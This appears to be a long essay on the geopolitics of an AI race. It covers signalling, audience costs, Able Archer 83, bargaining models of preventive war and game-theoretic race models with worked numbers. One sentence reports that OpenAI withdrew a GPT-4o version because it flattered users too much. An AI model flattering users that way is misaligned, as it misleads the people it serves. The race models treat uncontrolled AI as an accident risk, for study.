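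Other signals of resolve are more dangerous because they make the sender more willing to fight. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observed that mobilising an army costs a country money whether or not it fights, but also improves its chances of winning if it does, so it has less reason to back down. A government that moved its best AI models into its cyber command as a warning could likewise have more to gain from an attack than before.

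### Do leaders pay for backing down?

A public promise commits a leader only if someone will punish him for breaking it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses political support at home, and these "audience costs" grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader who doesn't intend to fight should therefore back down early, so those who stay in a crisis reveal that they are probably serious. A country whose public is better able to punish retreat, such as a democracy, is less likely to be the one that backs down.

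Audience-cost theory became very influential, but historians and political scientists have struggled to find evidence of it in practice. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reported finding hardly any audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders avoided clear threats because they didn't want to be trapped by them. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said, and it cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats didn't think about democratic politics in the way the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played a secondary part, the public was already hawkish before the leader threatened anything.

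Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen crises between great powers. Quek quotes him as saying it is hard to find any case in which audience costs "played much of a role at all".

Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that leaders who fear being punished for backing down will avoid bluffing in public, so historians will rarely find cases of such punishment. This makes the lack of examples less damaging to the theory, but it doesn't make audience costs a practical means of communication. If leaders seldom make clear public threats, their rivals have few chances to learn from them. Authoritarian governments that don't expect voters to punish a retreat may also ignore the threats that leaders do make.

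A warning is particularly dangerous when the leader who gives it feels bound by it but the other government doesn't realize this. Suppose an American president promises on television to cut a country off from American computing power if its hackers break into another AI laboratory. The president may feel bound by the promise, while the foreign government thinks it was meant only for American viewers and carries on as before. Americans could make the same mistake. Quek cites research that finds audience costs in authoritarian countries, so Americans could dismiss a Chinese warning that officials in Beijing felt unable to take back.

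### Words meant for someone else

Most public statements about AI aren't addressed to foreign governments. The head of an AI company may try to raise money by telling investors that it will reach superintelligence first, and to attract recruits by telling them that the work will change history. Politicians tell voters that their country is winning. Foreign intelligence services can read all of these statements. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. An executive who exaggerates to investors might worry about being sued, but probably not about how a foreign defence ministry will interpret the claim.

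One example is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, which Rendall and colleagues quote as a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. An American legislator probably associates the Manhattan Project with generous funding and brilliant scientists working to a deadline, while a Chinese official may think of a secret weapons programme that ended with the destruction of two cities.

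The official should ask how often an advisory commission would recommend such a thing if the US government had no plan to seek dominance. This would probably happen quite often, since advisers make bold proposals all the time and governments ignore many of them. If so, the recommendation is, as evidence, more like the data centres than the leaked directive. An official who mistook the commission's advice for a government order would treat it like a leaked directive, and might raise his estimate from 27 per cent to well over half.

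Chinese military researchers seem to have interpreted a company's scientific results in a similar way. AlphaGo, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, became better than any human at the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, even though the company is based in London and AlphaGo was playing a board game.

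The researchers' view was understandable, because a company's abilities can become a state's abilities fairly quickly. The US government has since awarded contracts for military uses of AI to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. But a company's abilities are much weaker evidence of what the state intends, because the company may build a system for reasons that nobody in government shares.

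Repetition makes this problem worse. CSET thinks that matching messages from governments and companies can make a commitment more credible, and the same should be true of a threat. In September 2026, while Americans argued about whether to regulate AI, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Executives often talk about a race as well. Suppose a country planning a bid for dominance is one and a half times as likely to produce each such remark as a country that isn't. A foreign analyst who initially saw a 20 per cent chance of such a bid would raise the estimate to 36 per cent after treating a president's remark and an executive's remark as independent evidence. If the executive was only repeating a popular phrase, the estimate should be 27 per cent.

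Even well-meant messages can have unintended effects. American officials have promoted "democratic AI", which has built-in protections for human rights and privacy. CSET notes that this could alienate partners who don't share those values and invite accusations of hypocrisy. The officials may see their message as a promise about their own conduct, while a non-democratic government could take it as criticism or an attempt to exclude it.

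### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staffs in Western Europe rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a regular exercise called Able Archer. The timing was bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had also spent two years looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, under a programme called RYaN.

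According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, the signs of preparation for war included lights burning late in government offices. But lights burn late for many reasons, such as a budget deadline. An officer who reports them without asking how common they are in peacetime will send home many alarming reports that provide almost no evidence of preparation for war.

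The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence work for the White House, concluded in a secret 1990 report that the Soviet alarm had been real. During the exercise, Soviet commanders had put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The board thought American analysts had been too confident when they reported in 1984 that Moscow did not truly expect an attack. It feared that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge.

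In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that the danger of war during NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise was largely a myth. Soviet-bloc intelligence services knew about the exercise and recognised it as an exercise. RYaN, the Soviet programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was still rudimentary, and Miles found no sign that leaders in Moscow had thought war was about to begin.

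Miles has better evidence about what leaders believed than the board, which had to infer it from military movements and intelligence reports. The alert is hard to dismiss, but commanders can raise readiness as a precaution even when they are fairly sure an exercise is harmless. The most important Soviet files remain closed, so neither side can settle the question. On present evidence, it seems unlikely that the world came close to nuclear war that week, and more likely that some Soviet officers were nervous while their leaders were not.

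Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level of American forces. The board thought he had made the right decision, though he didn't know how serious the situation might be. Raising the alert level could have made things worse, because Soviet officers would have seen real American preparations in the middle of a simulated nuclear war, and those would have been much harder to explain as part of a routine exercise.

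Soviet-bloc intelligence services could compare a military exercise with earlier ones, but analysts who watch AI laboratories have no such routine for comparison. If a laboratory suddenly doubled its security and stopped publishing its research, a foreign government would have few earlier cases to help it decide whether the laboratory was hiding a breakthrough or had caught an employee stealing trade secrets.

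### Would a faster race be easier to read?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the long and confusing period before AGI arrives. She applies Jervis's security dilemma to this period, when companies keep much of their progress in private code and data and rival governments can only guess at it. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty causes miscalculation, getting through this period quickly could be safer.

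Kreps also expects AGI to help. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so discover a misunderstanding before acting on it. If rivals used compatible simulations, they might at least agree about the likely consequences of a move. Kreps accepts that such systems could make errors, and that a government that trusted them too much could escalate because of one.

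Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments and leading companies could follow one another's progress through published test results, estimates of computing power and similar evidence. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes the uncertain period very long. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates have fallen quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If they are right, a faster race would remove much less uncertainty.

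Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is a large part of the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Companies in close competition cut corners. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test one. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, a fault that more careful testing might have caught.

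He fears the same haste would spread to governments. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, to set up regular contacts between their armed forces, and to agree on ways to avoid misunderstandings. With AI, the balance of power could appear to change within weeks, and a government might launch a preventive attack because it thought it had no time to find out more.

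Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. If each uncertain year carries a 2 per cent chance of war, the chance over 20 years is about 33 per cent. Shortening the period to 5 years would reduce it to about 10 per cent, as Kreps would hope. But if haste raised the yearly chance to 8 per cent, the chance over those 5 years would be about 34 per cent, roughly the same as over the original 20. Nobody knows either yearly figure, so the choice between the two views depends on whether a faster race would also be more open.

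Brundage doubts that openness would come by itself. Visible signs alone probably won't distinguish civilian from military computing, so he thinks governments would need agreed ways to check, and those take time to develop. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and that a state with a temporary lead may prefer to hide it. In a faster race, a lead of a few months could be worth more, which would give the leader a stronger reason for secrecy just when its rivals most needed to know what it was doing.

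## Why might rivals fight even if they understand each other?

If the openness that Kreps hopes for came about, and two governments knew exactly how capable each other's AI was and how each meant to use it, they would still have disputes. But they would seem to have no reason to fight over them, because a war would destroy things that both could have used. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so some peaceful deal should leave each of them better off than war. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from that deal.

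Fearon thought many familiar explanations of war don't show why the rivals failed to reach an agreement instead. The lack of a common government makes war possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. The security dilemma explains why frightened states arm, but not why two of them couldn't negotiate an agreement that both preferred to war. Fearon also set aside explanations based on irrational leaders, and on leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought the second kind very important in practice.

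### The bargaining range

Imagine that governments A and B both claim the output of a chip factory, which is worth 100 to whoever gets all of it. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can therefore expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. If they divide the output peacefully and A gets between 60 and 80, both do better than they could expect to by fighting. If A gets 70, each side gets 10 more than it could expect from a war.

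Theorists call this set of deals the bargaining range. If A wins with probability *p*, and war does *a* units of harm to A and *b* to B, A prefers any share above 100*p* − *a* to war. B prefers peace if A's share is below 100*p* + *b*. The range is *a* + *b* wide, so it exists whenever war harms either side. The odds of winning determine where it lies. If A's chance were 0.4, the range would run from 30 to 50, and A would get a much worse deal but still prefer it to fighting.

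According to Fearon, three things could keep rational governments from reaching a deal they would both prefer to war: private information they have reasons to misrepresent, promises they can't be trusted to keep, and stakes they can't divide.

Private information can cause a war. Suppose B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 0.7 or 0.4, because A keeps its best military AI secret. A strong A would refuse anything below 60, while a weak A would accept 30. If B offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If B offers 30, it keeps 70 when A is weak, but when A is strong they fight and B can expect only 20. If B thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 45 on average, so B should make it even though it carries a 50 per cent chance of war.

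If A announced that it was strong, B would have little reason to believe it, because a weak A would gain 30 by being believed. A demonstration might be more convincing. But if A's system works by exploiting flaws in B's networks, a demonstration would show B which flaws to repair.

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations. Even in his example, a dispute over which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, governments could compensate the loser in some other way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a deal exists even when nobody can divide the prize. This could apply to AI, since only one country can be first to superintelligence. A and B could hold a lottery that gave A the same 0.7 chance of winning that it would have in a war. The lottery would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B, compared with 60 and 20 from fighting. But the loser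 could reject the result and go to war anyway. Powell concluded that indivisible stakes are a problem of keeping promises, which leaves two explanations.

He also thought that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, although fighters usually know each other's strength well after the first few years. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims, but learning more about them made it more willing to fight. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, he could see no "way of accommodating him". A government that became certain its rival meant to dominate it with superintelligence might also become more willing to fight.

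### When power shifts too fast

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A rising state has every reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, so Fearon asked why it doesn't satisfy the declining state with concessions. It can easily make concessions today, but it can't guarantee that it will keep making them once it is strong. Powell worked out when this problem leads to war even though both sides have complete information.

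Suppose a rising state and a declining state have a prize of 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. The winner of a war today keeps both prizes, and war costs each side 10. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning today but only a 5% chance tomorrow.

The declining state can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from fighting today. If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize of 100. The rising state could get 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 by fighting tomorrow, so it won't settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 15. Waiting is worth at most 115 in total, so the declining state attacks.

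The rising state can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from the war, so it would willingly give up all of today's prize and promise 40 of tomorrow's. The declining state would then get 140 and the rising state 60, which is better for both than fighting. But tomorrow the rising state could get 85 instead of 60 by breaking its promise, and both sides know this today. The declining state therefore fights because of the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it has no fear of being attacked.

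The outcome depends on how far its odds fall:

| Declining state's odds tomorrow | What the rising state can get by fighting tomorrow | Most the declining state can get by waiting | What the declining state gets by fighting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85 | 115 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 150 | 130 |

If the odds fall only to 0.4, waiting can bring as much as 150 and peace holds. The turning point is 0.2.

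Powell's general rule is that no deal will hold if the amount the rising state could get by fighting grows by more than war would waste in total. In the first row of the table, the rising state could get 50 by fighting today and 85 by fighting tomorrow. This growth of 35 exceeds the 20 that war would waste, so no deal that the rising state would keep can satisfy the declining state. In the last row, the rising state could get 50 on either day, so there is a deal that it would keep and the declining state would accept.

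The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the two sides divide the same total of 200 over four rounds worth 50 each, and the declining state's chance of winning a war falls in steps from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0.05. Fighting at the start is still worth 130 to the declining state. If it waits, it can get 50 in the first round and as much as 85 of the remaining 150, because the rising state could get only 65 by fighting in the second round. Waiting is therefore worth up to 135, which is more than fighting, and the later steps are small enough for peace to hold in those rounds too. The declining state ends up just as weak, but its decline is slow enough for each side to keep its promises.

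Powell found the same mechanism when striking first brings a large advantage, and when states bargain over something that affects their future strength. He gives the Golan Heights in the 1967 war as an example of the second case. Advanced chips could be another. If a government conceded chips to a rival to settle a dispute, the rival could use them to build better AI and then demand more.

A state may also fight because peace is expensive, even if its rival isn't gaining on it. Powell showed that a state may prefer to fight if maintaining the forces that deter its rival costs more in the long run than trying to remove the threat. For example, if matching a rival's AI cost a government 15 units a year for ten years, it would spend 150, and it might be tempted by an attack that it expected to cost 100 and end the competition.

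### What leaders would have to believe about AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what makes preventive attacks attractive in general, then considers three scenarios in which AGI might lead to one. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), that the final version, published by RAND, lists four main variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

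In the two-day example, the expected shift is the fall from 0.7 to 0.05, the effectiveness of an attack is 0.7, and the cost is 10.

The fourth is about what the rising state would do with its strength. The example assumes it would take everything it could. Suppose instead that the declining state thought there was an even chance that the rising state would split tomorrow's prize equally. Tomorrow would then be worth up to 32.5 on average, the midpoint between 15 and 50, and waiting would be worth up to 132.5, slightly more than fighting. So a rival's reputation for restraint can prevent a war even if the shift in power is enormous. Patell and Guest think such reassurance would work best while adversaries are still unsure what the leader would do.

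The RAND study argues that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect that these changes will come quickly and that the first country to get AGI will keep its lead. A slow spread of AI through armies and economies would be more like the four-round example, in which the declining state has time to adjust and each concession is small.

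Even so, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The two-day example suggests one possible reason. If the declining state's chance of winning today were 0.5 instead of 0.7, fighting would be worth 90 to it and waiting could be worth up to 115, so the rising state could offer it enough to prevent an attack. A state that already had AGI would probably have a better chance of winning today, so it would be harder to satisfy.

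Clark concluded from the study that governments could lower the risk by making data centres, power plants and their suppliers harder to attack. If AGI depends on a few huge sites, an attacker needs to destroy only those. If spreading the work over many protected sites reduced the attacker's chance of success in the example from 0.7 to 0.6, fighting would be worth 110, less than the 115 from waiting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and think the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

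### Would AI really change the odds so much?

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power in a way that makes preventive war rational. In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The state could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the rival could set up decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep their control systems off any network, or find other ways to deliver them. So even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help people turn societies against themselves.

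If he is right, nuclear weapons make a preventive war less attractive in two ways. The declining state has less to fear from waiting, because its deterrent will still protect it after it declines. War would also be far more destructive. Even if each side's losses in the original example only rose from 10 to 20, fighting would be worth 120 to the declining state and waiting up to 125, so it would keep the peace even though its odds were about to collapse.

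His argument is less reassuring about disputes in which nobody's survival is at stake. A country with a surviving deterrent could still lose export markets, allies or influence over its neighbours to a rival with better AI. Those losses would hardly justify a nuclear war, but they might seem to justify a cyberattack on the rival's data centres, especially one the attacker could deny. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, notes that covert attacks weaken the threat of retaliation because the victim may not know whom to punish. Some strategists propose making the threat of sabotage official policy.

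CNAS's doubts about turning AGI into power are another reason not to expect a sudden shift. A state would first have to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. AGI's arrival may also be gradual and hard to see from outside, so nobody could be sure when it would be too late for an attack to help. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. If theft worked, the lagging state's odds might recover, and it would have less reason to attack.

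But the same study advises the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Governments routinely plan for many things they never do, but this recommendation still shows that preventive action is part of the American debate.

### Does disbelief keep the peace?

Many leaders may not believe that AGI will transform the balance of power. Suppose the declining state's leader thinks the state's odds of winning a war will either fall to 0.05 or stay at 0.7. If they stay at 0.7, the rising state could get only 20 by fighting tomorrow, so waiting could bring the declining state up to 180, compared with 130 from fighting today. An attack makes sense only if the leader is more than about 77 per cent sure that the odds will fall. If war cost each side 20, an attack would not make sense even if the leader were certain of this.

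Clark noted that advisers who convince government leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may also make a preventive attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant could be worse, because they would be unprepared for everything else that AI might do. In the calculation above, a leader who is 60 per cent sure of a collapse has good reason to wait, which suggests that advisers should at least be candid about their doubts.

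Mistaken beliefs can also lead a state to attack. A leader who was 80 per cent sure of the fall would value waiting at 128 at most and so would attack, even if AGI would never change the odds. This is why Rendall and colleagues are not fully reassured by Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike. Mueller likewise thinks stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do.

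The reply is sound but incomplete. A mistaken fear has to be very strong to justify war against a nuclear power, because the attacker would be accepting an immediate danger to escape one that may never come. Uncertainty could also make leaders cautious. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* predicts that uncertainty about AGI will make preventive action more tempting but also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and closeness of the danger remain unclear.

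### China's bomb, 1963–64

American leaders faced a decision of this kind in the early 1960s, as China neared its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

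American officials went on to consider air strikes on China's nuclear programme and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that the drawbacks of an attack would outweigh the benefits. He thought Chinese leaders were unlikely to use the bomb first unless their own survival was in danger, because China would have a small arsenal and the United States an overwhelming one. He also expected much of the world to condemn an attack, which would probably only delay the programme.

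In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. They also approached Moscow again about joint action, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

All four of the RAND study's variables help to explain the decision not to attack. Robert Johnson expected only a small shift in power, the attack might not have worked, it would have seriously harmed American interests, and a nuclear war with China did not seem inevitable. The doubts about whether it would work were well founded. American analysts had been looking mainly for plutonium, and in August they judged that China probably didn't have enough material to test a bomb before the end of the year. The bomb China exploded in October used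 enriched uranium, so a raid based on those estimates could have missed the source of that uranium.

This case supports the view that governments rarely launch preventive attacks on major powers, even when they are much stronger and badly frightened. But it can't show what they would do if they expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because Robert Johnson's argument for waiting depended on the United States remaining far ahead. Other governments have attacked in easier circumstances. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq, which was a single known target in a country with no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

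As a target, an American or Chinese AI programme would be more like China's nuclear weapons programme than Iraq's reactor, because it belongs to a nuclear power and an attacker might not know where all the important parts are. A developer can also copy a trained model to another site, so bombing the data centre where it was trained might destroy the computers but not the model.

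## What do mathematical models of an AI race predict?

A government that can't destroy a rival's AI programme may try to build powerful AI first. Such a race could end badly even if nobody attacked anyone, because a team in a hurry might build a system it couldn't control. Researchers use mathematical models to try to work out when rivals would take that risk. The models also help to locate disagreements, since two people who accept the same model but expect different results must disagree about some payoff or probability.

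### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

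A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's ability could be anything from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, both choose full safety and each has a 50 per cent chance of building a working AI. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but a tenth of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of building a working AI would fall to just over 49 per cent.

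Now suppose that one team has an ability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If each knows only its own ability, its best choice in this example is a safety level of half that ability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If both teams know both abilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If it chose a higher level, the weaker team could overtake it by cutting its own safety almost to zero, and would do so, because even a tiny chance of success is better than letting the other side win.

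Averaged over all possible abilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous by increasing the risk of accidents caused by haste. Sarah Kreps argues, in her volume with colleagues, that clearer information about progress would make wars that start through miscalculation less likely. The two claims are compatible, because openness could reduce the risk of such wars while raising the risk of accidents.

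The model is always safest when teams know nobody's ability, including their own, but knowing only their own ability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and abilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when teams know only their own ability and 67 per cent when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that complete ignorance was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Such ignorance is hard to imagine in 2026, when developers can test their own models and compare them with their rivals'.

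Extra teams usually increase the danger. They can reduce it if teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and abilities from 0 to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

These results assume that cutting safety makes a team faster, and they depend on how much faster. If abilities ranged only from 0 to 0.2, a small cut in safety could easily decide the race. Two completely ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 would then choose a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

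### When the side that is behind gambles

Teams in that model make a single choice, so they can't wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, with some chance of moving up a level after every round. In each round it can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A simpler version is safer when used by a state that could have built a more capable one, and a state that reaches level 3 can win without any risk.

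If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. If the race ends safely, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses an amount equal to its enmity, which is always less than 1. Neither state would therefore choose certain disaster over defeat, but a state that expects to be defeated may accept a considerable risk of disaster to avoid defeat.

For example, a state at level 1 might have a weapon that gives it a 3 per cent chance of winning in each round and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Its rival, at level 2, understands the same weapon better, so it has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The rival could also use a more powerful weapon, but with an 11 per cent chance of disaster. A state has only a 1 per cent chance in any round of learning enough to move up a level.

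If enmity is 0.9, the lagging state uses its weapon immediately, because it will probably lose if it waits and losing is almost as bad as a disaster. The race then has about a 41 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the lagging state had already caught up, both states would use the simpler weapon carefully and the chance would be about 7 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the lagging state prefers to wait, and the chance is about 7 per cent whether or not it has caught up.

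A state that is far behind may have so little chance of winning that it doesn't take extra risks. The most dangerous laggard is hostile and just capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety. The leader may then take more risks itself, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and neither state will use the most capable version if it carries a 25 per cent chance of disaster. The states wait, and use a simpler version only if they draw level, so the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent. If engineers reduced the danger of the most capable version to 15 per cent, both states would use it immediately, and the overall chance would rise to about 16 per cent. Even if engineers reduced that version's danger almost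 to 5 per cent, the overall chance would still be slightly higher than the original 4 per cent.

Safety research may still be a good idea. Very hostile states may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case any improvement helps. The finding is more worrying for weapons that governments don't yet trust enough to use, such as fully autonomous ones. A partial improvement might persuade a government to use such a weapon while it is still quite dangerous.

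Both findings held when Stafford and his co-authors added more states, removed the perfectly safe level of knowledge, or made disasters harm only the state that caused them. But where the game had several equilibria, they studied the least dangerous one, so their estimates are closer to a best case. They also assumed that a laggard can win without catching up first. If the race ended as soon as one side was far enough ahead, they would expect the worst corner-cutting just before the laggard gave up.

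### When would two countries hold back?

Neither of these models explains why a country would invest in the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares the value of coming first with the danger of going fast. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less on safety. Exactly one will get AGI, and each has an even chance if they choose the same pace. If either accelerates, both face the risks of a more dangerous AGI.

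Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of being first, and the extra danger costs each country 10. With these invented numbers, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **A accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

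This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 when they could have had 60.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize from 60 to 76, a gain of 16, while the shared danger lowers its expected payoff by 10. In general, if coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and a country that holds back alone has a chance *x* of being first, the gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the loss from the shared danger, *c*.

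If *c* were 20, accelerating alone would be worth only 56, and the game would become a stag hunt, in which a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The required confidence is the gain divided by *c*, or 16/20, so the country would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. If *c* were 32, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger. If they didn't, the less worried country could decide the outcome. Suppose country A expected a shared loss of 40 and country B expected 10. B would accelerate whatever A did, and if A knew this, it would accelerate too. Convincing one government that racing is dangerous may therefore achieve little unless its rival is also convinced.

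Countries can also revise their decisions as they go. In the repeated version of the game, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and if it doesn't, the countries play again. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, the chance is 10 per cent a round, and until AGI arrives, AI earns each country the same amount at either pace. Both hold back, but each will accelerate permanently if it sees the other accelerate.

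If A accelerates first, it gains 16 only if AGI arrives in that same round, so the gain averages 1.6. After that, B accelerates too and A loses its advantage, but the extra danger remains and lowers A's payoff by 10. A should therefore hold back, even though it should accelerate in the one-shot game. If the chance of AGI arriving were above 62.5 per cent a round, the average immediate gain would exceed 10 and cooperation would break down.

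A round here lasts as long as it takes the other country to notice and respond. If a government could hide a crash programme for two years, the relevant probability would be that of AGI arriving within those two years. Better monitoring would make each round shorter, so a country that cheated would have less time to benefit. This is one reason Abraham and his co-authors think cooperation requires reliable ways to check what the other side is doing. The model also suggests that restraint will be hardest to maintain when both sides think AGI is very close.

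Income before AGI arrives also matters. If each country had to choose one pace and keep to it until then, none could threaten to respond to another's acceleration. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country would hold back only if doing so earned it at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. This might happen if a crash programme took engineers away from products already making money. But if faster development also produced better products, income would be another reason to race.

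*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models rivals that can interfere with each other's work. It begins with a single game between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the game is another prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries end up sabotaging each other. This result requires each country to gain more from sabotage than it loses, including through any punishment that follows.

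Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes the growing danger that people will misuse AI, that it will pursue aims of its own, or that it will spread to more countries. This agrees with the earlier RAND report's finding that countries may cooperate if they fear a shared disaster more than they value winning. But repeated play, which makes competition worse in Root's games, can support restraint in the RAND report. Repetition alone is therefore not a good reason to expect cooperation. The ability to punish cheating helps, but a country that cheats may also use its early gains to win later rounds.

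### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

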